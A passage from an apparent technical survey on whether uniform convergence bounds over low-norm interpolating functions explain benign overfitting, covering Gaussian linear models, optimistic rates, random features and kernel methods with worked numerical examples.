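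The theorem leaves out information that ordinary uniform convergence bounds use. A model fit to data from Q can't match conflicting labels on repeated inputs, so its training error is about 0.28σ². With data from P, the training error is zero. A bound that depends on the training error, or on whether inputs repeat, can be large for Q and small for P. A bound that assumes a continuous input distribution doesn't have to be valid for Q.

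The noise variance is also lower under P, about 0.83σ² compared with σ² under Q, because the labels from P are averages. To turn a bound on the test error into a bound on the excess risk, we need to know the noise level, but the formulas in the theorem may not depend on it.

A bound that uses more information from the data may still fail to explain good interpolation. Bartlett and Long note that when overfitting is benign, the sample covariance gives a very poor estimate of the true eigenvalues. All but a small fraction of the sample eigenvalues are within a constant factor of one another. The known formulas for the excess risk depend on the true eigenvalues, and the training inputs provide little information about the small ones.

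The construction does not apply to a bound that covers only functions with zero training error. Samples from Q repeat inputs with different noisy labels, so no function fits them exactly, and the bound can hold for Q without being large for P.

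## Does uniform convergence work if it covers only interpolating functions?

Uniform convergence over interpolating functions works for linear regression with Gaussian data. Among functions that have a small norm and fit every training label, the largest test error approaches the Bayes risk under essentially the same conditions that make overfitting benign. Zhou and colleagues proposed restricting uniform convergence in this way in 2020 and proved that it works in the junk-features model. Later work extended the result to general Gaussian features and to functions that fit the data almost exactly.

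### Leaving out functions that do not fit the data

An interpolation method never outputs the functions with high training error that defeated the earlier bounds, so we can leave them out and bound only

sup of L(f) over all f with ‖f‖ ≤ B and L̂(f) = 0.

The gap then equals the test error, and one-sided and two-sided bounds are the same.

The set of functions now depends on the training data, unlike the fixed classes in the earlier definitions. The idea is still standard. In *Does any of this stuff even work?*, a 2022 UBC lecture on the limits of uniform convergence, Sutherland traces it to Vapnik's 1982 book and Leslie Valiant's 1984 theory of learning from noiseless labels.

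The classical argument for a finite class is short. A classifier with an error rate above ε labels n independent examples correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. Adding up these probabilities over M classifiers shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class with zero training error has an error rate of at most

1 − (δ/M)^(1/n) ≤ ln(M/δ)/n.

For a thousand classifiers, a thousand examples and δ = 0.05, this is 0.0099. The two-sided bound for the same class was 0.073.

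This argument also applies to noisy labels. Suppose the Bayes risk is 10%. A classifier fixed in advance then fits 1,000 noisy labels with probability at most 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, so a class needs at least 6 × 10⁴⁵ classifiers to contain one interpolator on average. For a class of that size, the bound is 10.3%, which is close to the Bayes risk. The formula doesn't contain the noise level, but more noise requires a larger class, which raises the bound. For kernel methods, the norm would have to replace class size in the bound, and the bound would have to be just as accurate.

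### Bounds that tighten as the training error falls

An "optimistic" bound covers every function in a class but gets smaller as the training error falls. It therefore includes a bound for interpolators as a special case. Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari (2010), in *Optimistic Rates for Learning with a Smooth Loss*, proved a general version and borrowed the name from Dmitry Panchenko's lecture notes. Let C be the Rademacher complexity of the class for the worst possible inputs, and suppose the second derivative of the loss is at most H. With high probability, every f in the class satisfies

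L(f) ≤ L̂(f) + A·(√(H·L̂(f))·(ln n)^1.5·C + H·(ln n)³·C²),

plus confidence terms, where A is a constant below 100,000. When the training error is zero, only the term with C² remains. For a ball of fixed norm, C² shrinks like 1/n, while the basic bound shrinks like 1/√n.

The improvement comes from the loss flattening near a perfect prediction. For any non-negative function with second derivative at most H, the slope at a point is at most √(4H × the value there). The squared loss, for example, has slope 20 when a prediction is off by 10, but only 0.2 when it is off by 0.1. The contraction step in the basic bound uses the steepest slope anywhere in the class, which is far too large for functions that fit well.

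As a heuristic, we can replace the Lipschitz constant ρ in the basic bound with √(4H·L(f)). With zero training error, this gives L(f) ≤ 4√(H·L(f))·C, so L(f) ≤ 16H·C². A proof has to control the slope at each example, not just on average. Srebro and colleagues did this by converting Rademacher complexity into other complexity measures and back. This conversion introduces the logarithms and most of the large constant.

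Squared loss has H = 2, so the bound multiplies C² by 200,000·(ln n)³. If the norm limit is fixed, C² falls fast enough that the bound still goes to zero. But in the junk-features model, C² for a ball that contains the interpolant tends to σ². With 10,000 examples, the bound is about 160 million times σ², far too loose to prove consistency.

Zhou and colleagues suspected that a much tighter bound was true, because the existing proof was so indirect. They conjectured that, fairly generally, every interpolator of norm at most B has a test error of at most

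B²·E‖x‖²/n

plus a term that goes to zero.

### Unseen variance times spare norm

They then proved an exact result for the junk-features model. Let ŵ be the minimum-norm interpolant, and consider all interpolators with norm at most α‖ŵ‖ for some α ≥ 1. If τ/n goes to zero, where τ is the total variance of the junk features, the largest test error among these interpolators tends to

α²σ².

The main step is to measure how far an interpolator can move away from ŵ. Any other interpolator has the form ŵ + v, where v·xᵢ = 0 for every training input. Since ŵ is a weighted sum of the training inputs, it is orthogonal to v, and

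‖ŵ + v‖² = ‖ŵ‖² + ‖v‖².

The norm limit therefore caps ‖v‖² at B² − ‖ŵ‖², which we call the spare norm. The interpolators in the ball form a smaller ball centred on ŵ.

Next, let κ be the largest variance that v·x can have on new inputs when v has length 1 and v·xᵢ = 0 for every training input. This is the unseen variance, because the training inputs give no information about these directions. The test error of the worst interpolator in the ball is then

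L(ŵ) + κ(B² − ‖ŵ‖²) + a remainder.

The remainder lies between zero and 2√((L(ŵ) − σ²)·κ(B² − ‖ŵ‖²)). The upper bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For the lower bound, we point v in the direction of largest unseen variance and choose its sign so that the cross term is nonnegative. If ŵ is consistent, the remainder goes to zero whenever κ(B² − ‖ŵ‖²) stays bounded.

If v changes one informative weight by a in the junk-features model, the junk weights must cancel the effect on all n training examples. This requires a squared norm of about a²n/τ, the same as fitting noise of variance a². If v has length 1, a² is about τ/(n + τ). The junk weights have no effect on new inputs, so κ is also τ/(n + τ), or about τ/n.

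In the earlier case with n = 10,000, τ = 100 and σ² = 1, now with ten informative features and ‖w\*‖ = 1, the squared norm of ŵ is about 100 and κ is about 0.01. Their product is about 1, which equals σ². An interpolator with a norm 10% above the minimum has a squared norm about 21 above the minimum, so it adds at most about 0.01 × 21 = 0.21 to the test error, for a total of at most about 1.21σ². With twice the minimum norm, the test error can reach about 4σ².

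In the limit, a fixed amount of extra norm does not increase the error. In this example, one extra unit of norm can add up to 0.21 to the error. With a million examples and τ = 1,000, the minimum norm is about 32 and one extra unit adds at most 0.064. This tolerance matters in practice because, outside linear regression, algorithms rarely find the exact minimum-norm solution.

Covering only interpolating functions excludes the function from the previous section with a gap of about 9.5. That function changed an informative weight by 7.1, and its junk weights cancelled only a tenth of the effect on the training data, so it does not interpolate. Cancelling the whole effect would require a squared norm of about 5,000, far outside the ball.

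### Avoiding a circular proof

The argument above shows that the remainder vanishes only by assuming that ŵ is consistent. To prove consistency from uniform convergence, Zhou and colleagues started instead from the interpolator with the lowest possible test error. Nobody could compute it without knowing w\* and the covariance of the features, but its expected test error has a simple formula,

σ²(p − 1)/(p − 1 − n),

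where p is the total number of features. This is about 2σ² when p = 2n and about 1.01σ² when p = 100n. No interpolator can do better, so none is consistent if p grows only in proportion to n.

In the worked example p is infinite, so this best interpolator has a test error of 1. Its squared norm is only about 0.11 above the minimum. Zhou and colleagues proved that any interpolator with no larger norm has a test error of at most 1 + 4κ × 0.11, which is about 1.004. The minimum-norm interpolator is one of these, so we can use uniform convergence to prove that it predicts well without assuming in advance that it does.

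The proof needs both the norm limit and zero training error. Without the norm limit, a function can fit the training data exactly and still have arbitrarily large test error. Even a typical interpolator may predict poorly. In *How abundant are good interpolators?*, Chen and El Alaoui (2026) studied linear classifiers for two Gaussian classes and for logistic labels, with few examples relative to the number of features. They proved that all but an exponentially small fraction of the classifiers that fit the training data have nearly the same error rate. Over a large range of settings in their numerical comparisons, this typical error rate was higher than that of the classifier found by gradient descent.

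This result assumes that the signal strength stays constant as the number of features grows. Theisen, Klusowski and Mahoney had earlier concluded that good interpolators are abundant, but Chen and El Alaoui point out that that analysis implicitly assumes the distance between the two classes grows with the dimension.

### General Gaussian features

In *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, Koehler, Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro proved the conjecture for linear regression with Gaussian features and any covariance matrix Σ. Their theorem also covers sets of weight vectors other than norm balls. It measures the size of a set by its Gaussian width,

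W = E [ sup over w in the set of |w·x| ],

where x is a random input. The width is the expected size of the largest prediction that any weight vector in the set makes at x. For Gaussian inputs, W/√n is the set's average Rademacher complexity, because a signed average of n inputs has the same distribution as x/√n. (This version of the complexity takes an absolute value around the sum.)

With high probability, every interpolator in the set has a test error of at most about

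W²/n,

apart from smaller terms. For a ball of radius B, the width is B·E‖x‖, which is at most B√Tr(Σ). The bound for interpolators is therefore

L(w) ≤ (1 + γ)·B²·Tr(Σ)/n,

where γ goes to zero as n grows. The leading constant is 1, with no logarithms.

In the worked example, the exact squared norm of ŵ is about 101 and the trace of Σ is 110, so the main term is 1.11, compared with a test error of 2 for predicting zero everywhere. But one of the smaller terms is substantial. It adds √(2·ln(32/δ)) times the radius of the set to the width before squaring, where the radius is the largest standard deviation of any prediction in the set. Here the radius is about 10 and the width about 105, so with δ = 0.05 this term increases the width by 34% and the bound by 80%.

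The large radius comes from the ten informative features, each with variance 1. Koehler and colleagues therefore split the covariance matrix into a strong part Σ₁ and a weak part Σ₂, and compute the width and the radius from Σ₂ alone. The error term then includes a multiple of √(rank(Σ₁)/n) to account for estimating the strong directions. The split is used only in the proof, so the learning algorithm doesn't need it. In the example, the trace falls to 100, the main term falls to 1.01, and the radius of the weak part is negligible.

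To turn the bound into a proof of benign overfitting, we also need to know how large the norm of the interpolant is. One way to fit the training data is to use w\* for the signal and add the smallest weight vector that fits the noise. By the triangle inequality, this gives

‖ŵ‖ ≤ ‖w\*‖ + √(1 + ε)·σ√(n/Tr(Σ₂)).

The term ε is small when n, the effective ranks of Σ₂ and the ratio R(Σ₂)/n are all large. Substituting this norm for B gives

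L(ŵ) ≤ (1 + γ)(1 + ε)·(σ + ‖w\*‖√(Tr(Σ₂)/n))².

The right-hand side tends to σ² under three conditions:

- the rank of Σ₁ is small compared with n
- ‖w\*‖²·Tr(Σ₂) is small compared with n
- the effective rank R(Σ₂) is large compared with n

These are essentially the conditions that Bartlett, Long and colleagues had found by analysing the formula for ŵ directly. The second condition is slightly weaker than theirs because it leaves out the variance of the strong directions. Convergence is slower, though. With ten strong directions and 10,000 examples, the error term is proportional to √(10/10,000), or 0.032, compared with 10/10,000, or 0.001, in the direct analysis.

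The norm estimate is also somewhat loose. In the example it is 11, while the actual norm is about 10.05, so the final bound is 1.21 instead of 1.01. The difference goes to zero as τ/n does.

The theorem also applies to other norms if we replace √Tr(Σ) with the expected dual norm of x. Koehler and colleagues used this to prove that the interpolator with the smallest sum of absolute weights can be consistent in a junk-features model. The result requires the logarithm of the number of junk features to grow faster than n. With n = 100, eⁿ features would be about 10⁴³.

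### Replacing a random matrix with two random vectors

The proof gets an exact constant by using Yehoram Gordon's 1985 comparison theorem for Gaussian processes instead of symmetrisation and contraction.

Write u = Σ^(1/2)(w − w\*), so that L(w) = σ² + ‖u‖². A weight vector fits the training data exactly if

Zu = ξ,

where Z is a matrix of independent standard Gaussian variables with n rows and ξ is the vector of label noise. The goal is to find the largest ‖u‖² that satisfies these n equations for some w in the set. This is hard to do directly, because every entry of Z affects the answer.

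Gordon's theorem lets us study a simpler problem, in which two independent Gaussian vectors G and H replace the matrix. G has n entries and H has one for each feature. The n equations become a single inequality:

‖ ‖u‖·G − ξ ‖ ≤ H·u.

If the maximum in the simpler problem stays below some level with high probability, so does the maximum in the original problem.

For large n, the squared length of G is close to n, the squared length of ξ is close to nσ², and the two vectors are almost orthogonal. Squaring the inequality therefore gives approximately

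n(‖u‖² + σ²) ≤ (H·u)².

The left side is exactly n·L(w). Dividing by n gives L(w) ≤ (H·u)²/n, and H·u is at most about the Gaussian width.

The formula W²/n doesn't contain σ², but a weight vector can satisfy the inequality only if H·u is large enough to cover both its prediction error and the noise. So at least for this model, a norm-based measure can reflect the noise level, which Belkin had doubted.

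### How much data the theorem needs

The leading constant of 1 holds only in the limit. At finite n, the theorem multiplies W²/n by 1 + β, where

β = c·(√(ln(1/δ)/n) + √(rank(Σ₁)/n)),

and requires β ≤ 1. Koehler and colleagues proved that c is at most 66. The theorem also requires δ ≤ ¼, so the lowest confidence level it covers is 75%. Even at this level and with no strong directions, n must be above about 6,000, and at that size the factor 1 + β is 2. Reducing the factor to 1.1 takes about 600,000 examples. With ten strong directions, as in the worked example, the theorem needs about 82,000 examples before it applies at all.

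*Optimistic Rates* (Zhou, Koehler and colleagues, 2021) reduced the constant to 32, which lowers the minimum sample size to about 1,420 without strong directions and about 19,000 with ten. The size of the constants probably reflects the proof more than the accuracy of the main term. In a simulation with 600 examples, one strong feature and about 12,000 weak ones, the bound was close to the actual test error for every ridge penalty tested.

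### Functions that almost fit the data

Numerical methods rarely reach a training error of exactly zero, and many people stop training early or add a small ridge penalty. A theorem about exact interpolators doesn't cover these cases. *Optimistic Rates* therefore extends the result to functions with any training error. Leaving out smaller terms, with high probability every w in the set satisfies

L(w) ≤ (√L̂(w) + C)², where C = W/√n.

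This is an optimistic bound with the right constants. When the training error is zero, it becomes the bound for interpolators.

The bound also holds for the function in the previous section that had a gap of about 9.5. That function has a training error of 41.5 and a test error of 51. Since C is 1 for the ball of radius 10, the bound on its test error is (√41.5 + 1)², or about 55. A bound on the gap that ignored the training error would have to be at least 9.5 for every function in the ball, including the good interpolants.

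The formula also explains why the amount of regularisation can matter so little. The table shows how ridge regression behaves in the worked example as the penalty λ increases. It omits the contribution of w\*.

| λ | Norm | Training error | C | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.03 | 2.5 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 1 |

Fitting more of the noise lowers √L̂ and raises C by the same amount, so their sum stays at σ. Zhou and colleagues proved in the 2021 paper that this holds in general when overfitting is benign. If we minimise the training error under a norm limit above ‖w\*‖, the test error tends to σ² uniformly over all such limits.

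Measuring complexity only over weight vectors at a given distance from w\*, much as local Rademacher complexity does, makes the bound accurate when overfitting is not benign. For ordinary least squares with half as many features as examples, the bound gives the correct limit of 2σ². With twice as many equally strong features as examples, it gives the correct value of 2σ² + ½‖w\*‖² for the minimum-norm interpolant.

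However, a bound that uses only the training error can't give the best rate. When the number of features is a fixed fraction of n, the test error of least squares typically varies by about σ²/√n. But other weight vectors have training error within a small multiple of σ²/√n of the minimum, and test error higher than that of least squares by at least a constant times σ²/n^(1/4). For n = 10,000, 1/√n is 0.01 and 1/n^(1/4) is 0.1. The training error of least squares also varies by about σ²/√n from sample to sample, so training error alone can't be used to distinguish these weight vectors from the least squares solution.

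### Applying uniform convergence to a simpler predictor

Negrea and colleagues instead apply two-sided uniform convergence to their surrogate, the minimum-norm interpolant of the noiseless labels. If r₀ is at most n, their bound on the expected test error of the actual interpolant is

σ² + c₁(σ² + ‖w\*‖²·‖Σ‖·√r₀)/√n + c₂σ²(k\*/n + n/R_{k\*}),

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. The second term comes from uniform convergence for the surrogates. The last term is the cost of fitting the noise, and it comes directly from the calculation by Bartlett, Long and colleagues. Negrea and colleagues observe that the earlier proof had already split the error in this way, as bias and variance, without describing it as a surrogate argument.

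Unlike the bound on interpolators, this approach doesn't need exact constants. The surrogate's gap can go to zero, so a large c₁ only means that more data is needed.

The first version of the surrogate theorem assumed slightly weaker conditions than those of Bartlett, Long and colleagues. Alexander Tsigler found an error caused by a missing assumption in a technical lemma. Negrea and colleagues corrected it by adopting the conditions of Bartlett, Long and colleagues, so the theorem no longer covers any new cases.

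They also proposed a way to build surrogates when there is no label noise to remove. We forget part of the training data, redraw it at random given what remains, and average over the classifiers the algorithm would produce. This average is the surrogate, and it has the same expected test error as the original classifier. We don't need a separate argument about the effect of noise, but we still have to show that the surrogate has low training error.

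In their example, the inputs are random strings of 2d bits, and the label depends on whether at most half the bits are 1. The learned classifier is correct everywhere except at the opposites of the training inputs, where every bit is flipped. It almost never errs on new data, but it misclassifies every example in a training set made of those opposites, so two-sided uniform convergence fails.

If the surrogate is built without the first k bits of each training input, it can no longer memorise the opposites precisely. The gap for the class of surrogates then becomes small once k is somewhat larger than log₂ n + ½·log₂ d. With 1,000 examples and 100-bit inputs, setting k = 20 bounds the original classifier's expected gap at about 0.014.

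Whether the explanation is informative depends on what we forget. If we forget nothing, the surrogate is the original classifier and uniform convergence fails as before. Forgetting everything makes the surrogate independent of the data, so uniform convergence holds trivially, but the surrogate's expected training error then equals the test error we wanted to bound.

### What each approach explains

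For linear regression, the surrogate method relies on a direct calculation for one interpolator, so it gives no guarantee for another whose norm is 10% above the minimum. The bound on low-norm interpolators covers this case and limits the test error to 1.21σ², so low norm and zero training error are together sufficient for good predictions.

In her 2022 lecture at UBC, Sutherland called the surrogate method "nice, but not really the same thing". She wanted to keep the advantages of uniform convergence, which applies to more than one predictor, gives more insight into why predictors generalise, and doesn't require a formula for the solution. Negrea and colleagues aim only to separate the part of generalisation that uniform convergence explains from the part it doesn't.

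The two approaches also differ in how they use the effective rank R, which measures how well the weak directions absorb noise. In the surrogate bound, R appears in the noise term, and the training data give little information about it. The interpolator bound needs R only to predict the norm before fitting, since we can measure the norm afterwards. If the weak directions absorb the noise poorly, the fitted norm is larger, and so is the bound on the test error.

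## Do the results for Gaussian linear models carry over to kernels?

The results carry over only in part. When the input dimension grows with the sample size, models with random nonlinear features behave much like Gaussian linear models. The bound over interpolators stays within a constant of the true test error, while the bound over the whole norm ball diverges. In a fixed dimension, the weak features of common kernels can't absorb noise well enough for consistency, even if we treat them as Gaussian. Separately, the proof of the bound with constant 1 requires Gaussian features, which kernels don't have.

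### Kernel features depend on each other

*Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* contains a small example of kernel features. The input z is uniform between 0 and π, and the features are cos(jz)/j for j from 1 to 2,000. Fitting 75 examples with the smallest sum of squared weights is kernel interpolation with eigenvalues 1/(2j²). Like the sine and cosine features on a circle, the features are uncorrelated but not independent, because z determines all of them. In the Gaussian model, we would draw the 150,000 entries of the feature matrix independently, but here 75 values of z determine them all.

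Gordon's comparison theorem, which replaces the feature matrix with two random vectors, applies only to Gaussian processes. Gaussian features also make large errors easy to detect from a sample. Any weighted sum of Gaussian features is itself Gaussian, so a function with a large average squared error makes noticeable errors on a large share of inputs. A weighted sum of cosines, however, can be a narrow bump, large at a few inputs and close to zero elsewhere, so a sample can easily miss it.

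When Koehler, Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro published *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, they knew of no reason why a tight bound should require Gaussian data, but they left open whether one holds for other distributions.

### Three curves for random features

*Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence in Random Feature Models* (Yang, Bai and Mei, 2021) compares the bounds with the true test error in a nonlinear model. The inputs are drawn uniformly from a sphere in d dimensions, and the labels are a linear function of the input plus noise of variance σ². Each of N features applies a fixed nonlinear function, such as a rectified linear unit, to the input's inner product with a random vector. The model fits a weighted sum of these features. As N grows, it approaches a kernel method.

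They derived formulas for three quantities in the limit where n, d and N grow in proportion:

- the largest one-sided gap over a norm ball
- the largest test error among the interpolators in the same ball
- the test error of the minimum-norm interpolant

The comparison uses a ball whose squared radius is 1.5 times the smallest squared norm of any predictor that fits the data exactly. The table shows how each quantity changes with n/d when the number of features is very large. For noisy labels, the last three rows show the excess over the Bayes risk.

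| Quantity | Noisy labels | Noiseless labels |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest squared norm that fits the data | grows like n/d | constant |
| Largest gap in the ball | grows like (n/d)^½ | falls like (n/d)^(−½) |
| Worst interpolator in the ball | constant | falls like (n/d)^(−1) |
| Minimum-norm interpolant | falls like (n/d)^(−1) | falls like (n/d)^(−2) |

With noisy labels, ten times as much data makes the norm-ball bound about three times as large, while the actual excess risk falls to a tenth of its value. The uniform convergence gap over the ball is roughly proportional to the ball's squared radius divided by √(n/d), which Yang and colleagues checked by growing the radius at five different rates. Since noise makes the squared radius grow like n/d, the gap grows like √(n/d).

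The bound over interpolators doesn't fall to the Bayes risk in the noisy case, but the choice of ball seems to explain this. In the junk-features model, interpolators with up to 1.5 times the minimum squared norm have test errors of up to 1.5σ², however much data we collect. We should therefore expect a constant excess over the Bayes risk here too, and a smaller one for a ball with a radius closer to the minimum norm. Yang and colleagues did not derive consistency from their bound.

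The earlier product of unseen variance and spare norm also explains the noiseless column. Without noise, the spare norm is constant and the unseen variance falls like d/n, so the worst interpolator's error falls at the same rate. The minimum-norm interpolant has no spare norm, and its error falls faster. Uniform convergence therefore proves that interpolation works without noise, but gives too slow a rate even when it covers only interpolators.

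All three quantities also decrease as features are added, and their distance from the limit is proportional to 1/N. So both bounds correctly predict that a larger model does better here, which a bound based on parameter count would not.

The formulas come from random matrix theory, and the theorem assumes two technical properties of the matrices without proving them. Yang and colleagues obtained the growth rates by fitting straight lines to the formulas on a logarithmic scale. Their simulations, with 500 features, 300 examples and 200 input coordinates, matched the formulas. The target is linear, though they expect a nonlinear part would act as extra noise when n is proportional to d. The results therefore don't describe a kernel learning a complicated function from many examples in a few dimensions.

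### Other losses and other labels

The Gaussian theorem originally required squared loss and labels that are linear in the features apart from independent noise. Zhou, Koehler and colleagues (2022), in *A Non-Asymptotic Moreau Envelope Theory for High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, removed both requirements. They used a smoothed version of the loss ℓ, called its Moreau envelope:

ℓₜ(v, y) = min over u of [ℓ(u, y) + t(u − v)²].

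Here v is the prediction and t > 0 sets the amount of smoothing. Leaving out small terms, they proved that with high probability every weight vector satisfies

(expected envelope on a new example) ≤ L̂ + tC²,

where C is again the complexity term, about ‖w‖√(Tr(Σ₂)/n) for the usual norm. For squared loss, minimising over u gives an envelope of exactly t/(1 + t) times the loss. We can therefore divide by this factor to get

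L ≤ (1 + 1/t)L̂ + (1 + t)C².

Setting t = √L̂/C turns the right-hand side into (√L̂ + C)², the optimistic bound from the previous section. The squared hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x))², has the same envelope property, so the bound also applies to large-margin classifiers.

The labels can now be any function of an independent noise variable and a few weighted sums of the features, so the average label may be nonlinear in the features, and the noise may be stronger for some inputs than for others. Under the same rank conditions as before, the test error of the minimum-norm interpolant approaches that of the best linear predictor.

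For a Lipschitz loss, the envelope argument halves the standard complexity term, so the factor of 2 from symmetrisation is avoidable, at least for Gaussian features. In the earlier example with norm 10 and 10,000 examples, the term would be 0.1 instead of 0.2.

Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Uniform Convergence with Square-Root Lipschitz Loss*, found a simpler condition. If the square root of the loss has slope at most √H in the prediction, then

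L ≤ (√L̂ + √H·C)²,

again up to small terms. Squared loss qualifies with H = 1, since its square root is the absolute error. So does the loss (|v| − y)², which arises when we observe only the magnitude of a signal. This loss has a corner at v = 0, so earlier optimistic bounds for smooth losses don't apply to it.

Both papers still assume Gaussian features. In 2022, Zhou and colleagues reported experiments suggesting that the theory holds more widely, and named kernel methods as a possible application if someone could prove that it does.

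### Matching covariance is not enough

Matching the covariance of the features is not always enough to extend a Gaussian theorem to other distributions. Zhou and colleagues showed this with an example in 2023, building on work by Ohad Shamir. Let x₁ be a standard Gaussian feature and set h = 1 + |x₁|. The other features are many weak Gaussian variables, all multiplied by h. They are uncorrelated with x₁ and with each other, but their total length depends on x₁. The label is y = h².

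The Gaussian theory would bound the interpolant's test error by about (E[h²])², which is 12.9. This bound is false, because even the best linear predictor without an intercept has a test error of E[h⁴], or 19.6.

The reason is that the same error takes less norm to fit at some inputs than at others. If an example's weak features are twice as long, fitting the same error takes a quarter of the squared norm. The interpolant's norm therefore measures an average in which each squared error is divided by h², and here the largest errors get the smallest weights. Zhou and colleagues proved a correct bound for this weighted error. The contradiction also requires errors that depend on h. With a linear target and independent noise, the Gaussian theory would predict a limit of σ²·E[h²]·E[1/h²], which is never below σ².

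This particular problem is mild for many kernels. The squared length of the weak features at an input x is

k(x, x) − Σ_{i≤k} μᵢψᵢ(x)².

On a circle with uniform inputs and a rotation-invariant kernel, the squared length of the weak features is the same at every x if we keep each sine together with its matching cosine, because their squares add up to 1. For the cosine features above, it is twice the average at z = 0, but for large k it is close to the average except near the two ends. The lengths of the weak features are then nearly constant, as in the Gaussian model, but the features still depend on each other.

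### Independent features that are not Gaussian

Other proofs of benign overfitting make weaker assumptions than Gaussian data. The interpolant that minimizes the usual norm has an explicit formula, and the weak features act as a ridge penalty whenever their part of the kernel matrix is close to τ times the identity. Fitting a residual vector r with these features then takes a squared norm of about ‖r‖²/τ, whether or not the features are Gaussian.

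*Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* extends the argument to norms that have no such formula. It assumes independent sub-Gaussian features and applies a central limit theorem. Each weak feature enters the calculation through a weighted sum of its values on the n examples, and this sum is nearly Gaussian when no single example dominates the weights. For the usual norm and p weak features, each with variance s², the result requires n to be much larger than ps² but much smaller than p. Bartlett, Long and colleagues had found the same conditions, up to logarithmic factors.

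The argument fails if we minimise the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose every feature is plus or minus a constant, and there are so many features that every pattern of signs occurs among them on the training data. The smallest sum that fits r is then proportional to the largest entry of r instead of its length, so a few extreme noise values can determine the fitted signal. For a suitable noise distribution, the excess risk is at least (σ² ln n)/9 with probability at least 1/5. With Gaussian features of the same covariance, overfitting would be benign. The example needs more than 2n·2ⁿ features, which is far from practical, but it shows that a Gaussian result can fail even when the features are independent and bounded.

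Kur and Bizeul (2026), in *Minimum Norm Interpolation via the Local Theory of Banach Spaces*, an extended version of a 2024 conference paper, proved a bound that doesn't assume independent features. It covers spaces of functions whose norm is 2-uniformly convex, which means that for some t > 0 all f and g satisfy

‖(f + g)/2‖² + t‖(f − g)/2‖² ≤ (‖f‖² + ‖g‖²)/2.

Every RKHS norm satisfies this with equality for t = 1. The bound uses Gaussian complexity, which is Rademacher complexity with Gaussian variables instead of random signs. For an RKHS with k(x, x) = 1 and a target of norm 1, it is of order 1/n up to a logarithm. The theorem requires, among other things, that fitting pure noise take a larger norm than fitting the signal, and that a function's size on the sample reflect its size on new inputs.

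However, this theorem bounds only the error left after averaging the interpolant over the noise, which Kur and Bizeul call the structural error. For a kernel method, the averaged interpolant is the interpolant of the noiseless labels, the same surrogate that Negrea and colleagues used. The theorem does not bound the error from fitting noise, which is the term that prevents consistency in fixed dimension.

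Kur and Bizeul bound the noise term only for linear regression with independent features and norms based on the pth power of the weights, for p between 1 and 2. When p = 1.5 and the target depends on a few of the d features, the structural error with n examples is of order d/n^1.5 and the noise term is of order n/d, ignoring constants and logarithms. Both are about 0.1 for 10,000 examples and 100,000 features.

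*Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces* (Kur and Pathak, 2026) uses arguments from high-dimensional geometry instead of Gordon's theorem to recover the known error rate for the interpolating model with the smallest sum of absolute weights. However, the proof still relies on independent Gaussian features.

### The tail of a power-law kernel

Even if the Gaussian theorem did apply to kernels, it couldn't prove consistency for eigenvalues μᵢ = i^(−a) with a > 1. The theorem splits off k strong directions and needs the remaining ones to have a large effective rank R_k. Replacing sums with integrals gives

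Σ_{i>k} μᵢ ≈ k^(1−a)/(a − 1) and Σ_{i>k} μᵢ² ≈ k^(1−2a)/(2a − 1).

Squaring the first and dividing by the second, we get

R_k ≈ k(2a − 1)/(a − 1)².

Consistency requires k to be small compared with n and R_k to be large compared with n. But R_k is a fixed multiple of k, so the two conditions can't both hold as n grows. Choosing a different set of k directions doesn't help, because the effective rank of the remaining directions is still at most a constant times k.

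For the Laplace kernel in d dimensions, a = 1 + 1/d and the formula simplifies to R_k ≈ d(d + 2)k. The multiple d(d + 2) is fixed for a given d, but it can be large. The table compares the smallest possible value of k/n + n/R_k, which gives the excess risk from noise up to constants, with the excess risk that the spectral formula predicts.

| d | R_k | Smallest k/n + n/R_k | Predicted excess risk / σ² |
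|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3k | 1.15 | 1 |
| 3 | 15k | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 120k | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 2,600k | 0.039 | 0.02 |

In 50 dimensions, the conditions for benign overfitting nearly hold at every sample size, but they do not hold in the limit. This agrees with the tempered limit of aσ², which is only slightly above σ² when the dimension d is large.

A bound can fail to prove consistency without diverging, as the norm of the interpolant shows. The approximation behind the spectral formula gives a squared norm of about σ²/κ, apart from the signal's contribution, where κ is the implicit ridge penalty. In the junk-features model, κ is about τ/n, which gives the familiar σ²n/τ. For a = 2, κ is about 2.47/n², so the squared norm is about 0.41σ²n².

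If we use the total variance of all the features, the main term of the bound is

0.41σ²n² × 1.64/n ≈ 0.67σ²n.

This is useless, since it grows in proportion to n while the test error tends to 2σ². Now split off k = cn strong directions for a small constant c. The remaining variance is about 1/(cn), and the main term becomes

0.41σ²n² × 1/(cn²) = 0.41σ²/c,

which no longer depends on n. The theorem also multiplies this by 1 + γ, where γ is about 66√c for very large n, and requires γ ≤ 1. The largest c it allows is 1/4,356, and the bound is then about 3,500σ². Better constants would reduce this figure, but no valid bound could go below the true limit of 2σ².

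With eigenvalues e^(−i), splitting off more directions doesn't help, because the effective rank R_k of the tail is about 2.2 for every k. The squared norm grows roughly like eⁿ. The theorem's error term never becomes small, so the theorem gives no guarantee at any sample size.

### Where the Gaussian approximation holds

Several groups have proved that the errors of certain models converge to those of a Gaussian model with the same covariance. Zhou and colleagues cite such results for random features and for inner-product kernels, which depend on two inputs only through their inner product. In the work on inner-product kernels, n grows like a power of the input dimension d, so d has to grow as well.

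These theorems describe the error of a particular fitted function, such as the ridge solution. A bound over interpolators has to cover the largest error among infinitely many functions. An approximation that is accurate for one function may be poor for the worst one. In 2022 Zhou and colleagues noted that it wasn't yet clear how to apply the existing techniques to their bounds.

In a fixed dimension, the approximation can fail even for the minimum-norm interpolant. For the one-dimensional Laplace kernel, it overestimates the excess risk, as noted earlier, but underestimates the norm. Two training inputs a small distance Δ apart add about h(ε₁ − ε₂)²/(2Δ) to the squared norm, where h is the bandwidth and ε₁ and ε₂ are their noise values. When inputs are random on an interval, neighbours are typically about 1/n apart, but some gaps are as small as 1/n². The sum of 1/Δ over all the gaps is about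 n² ln n, whereas equal gaps would give n².

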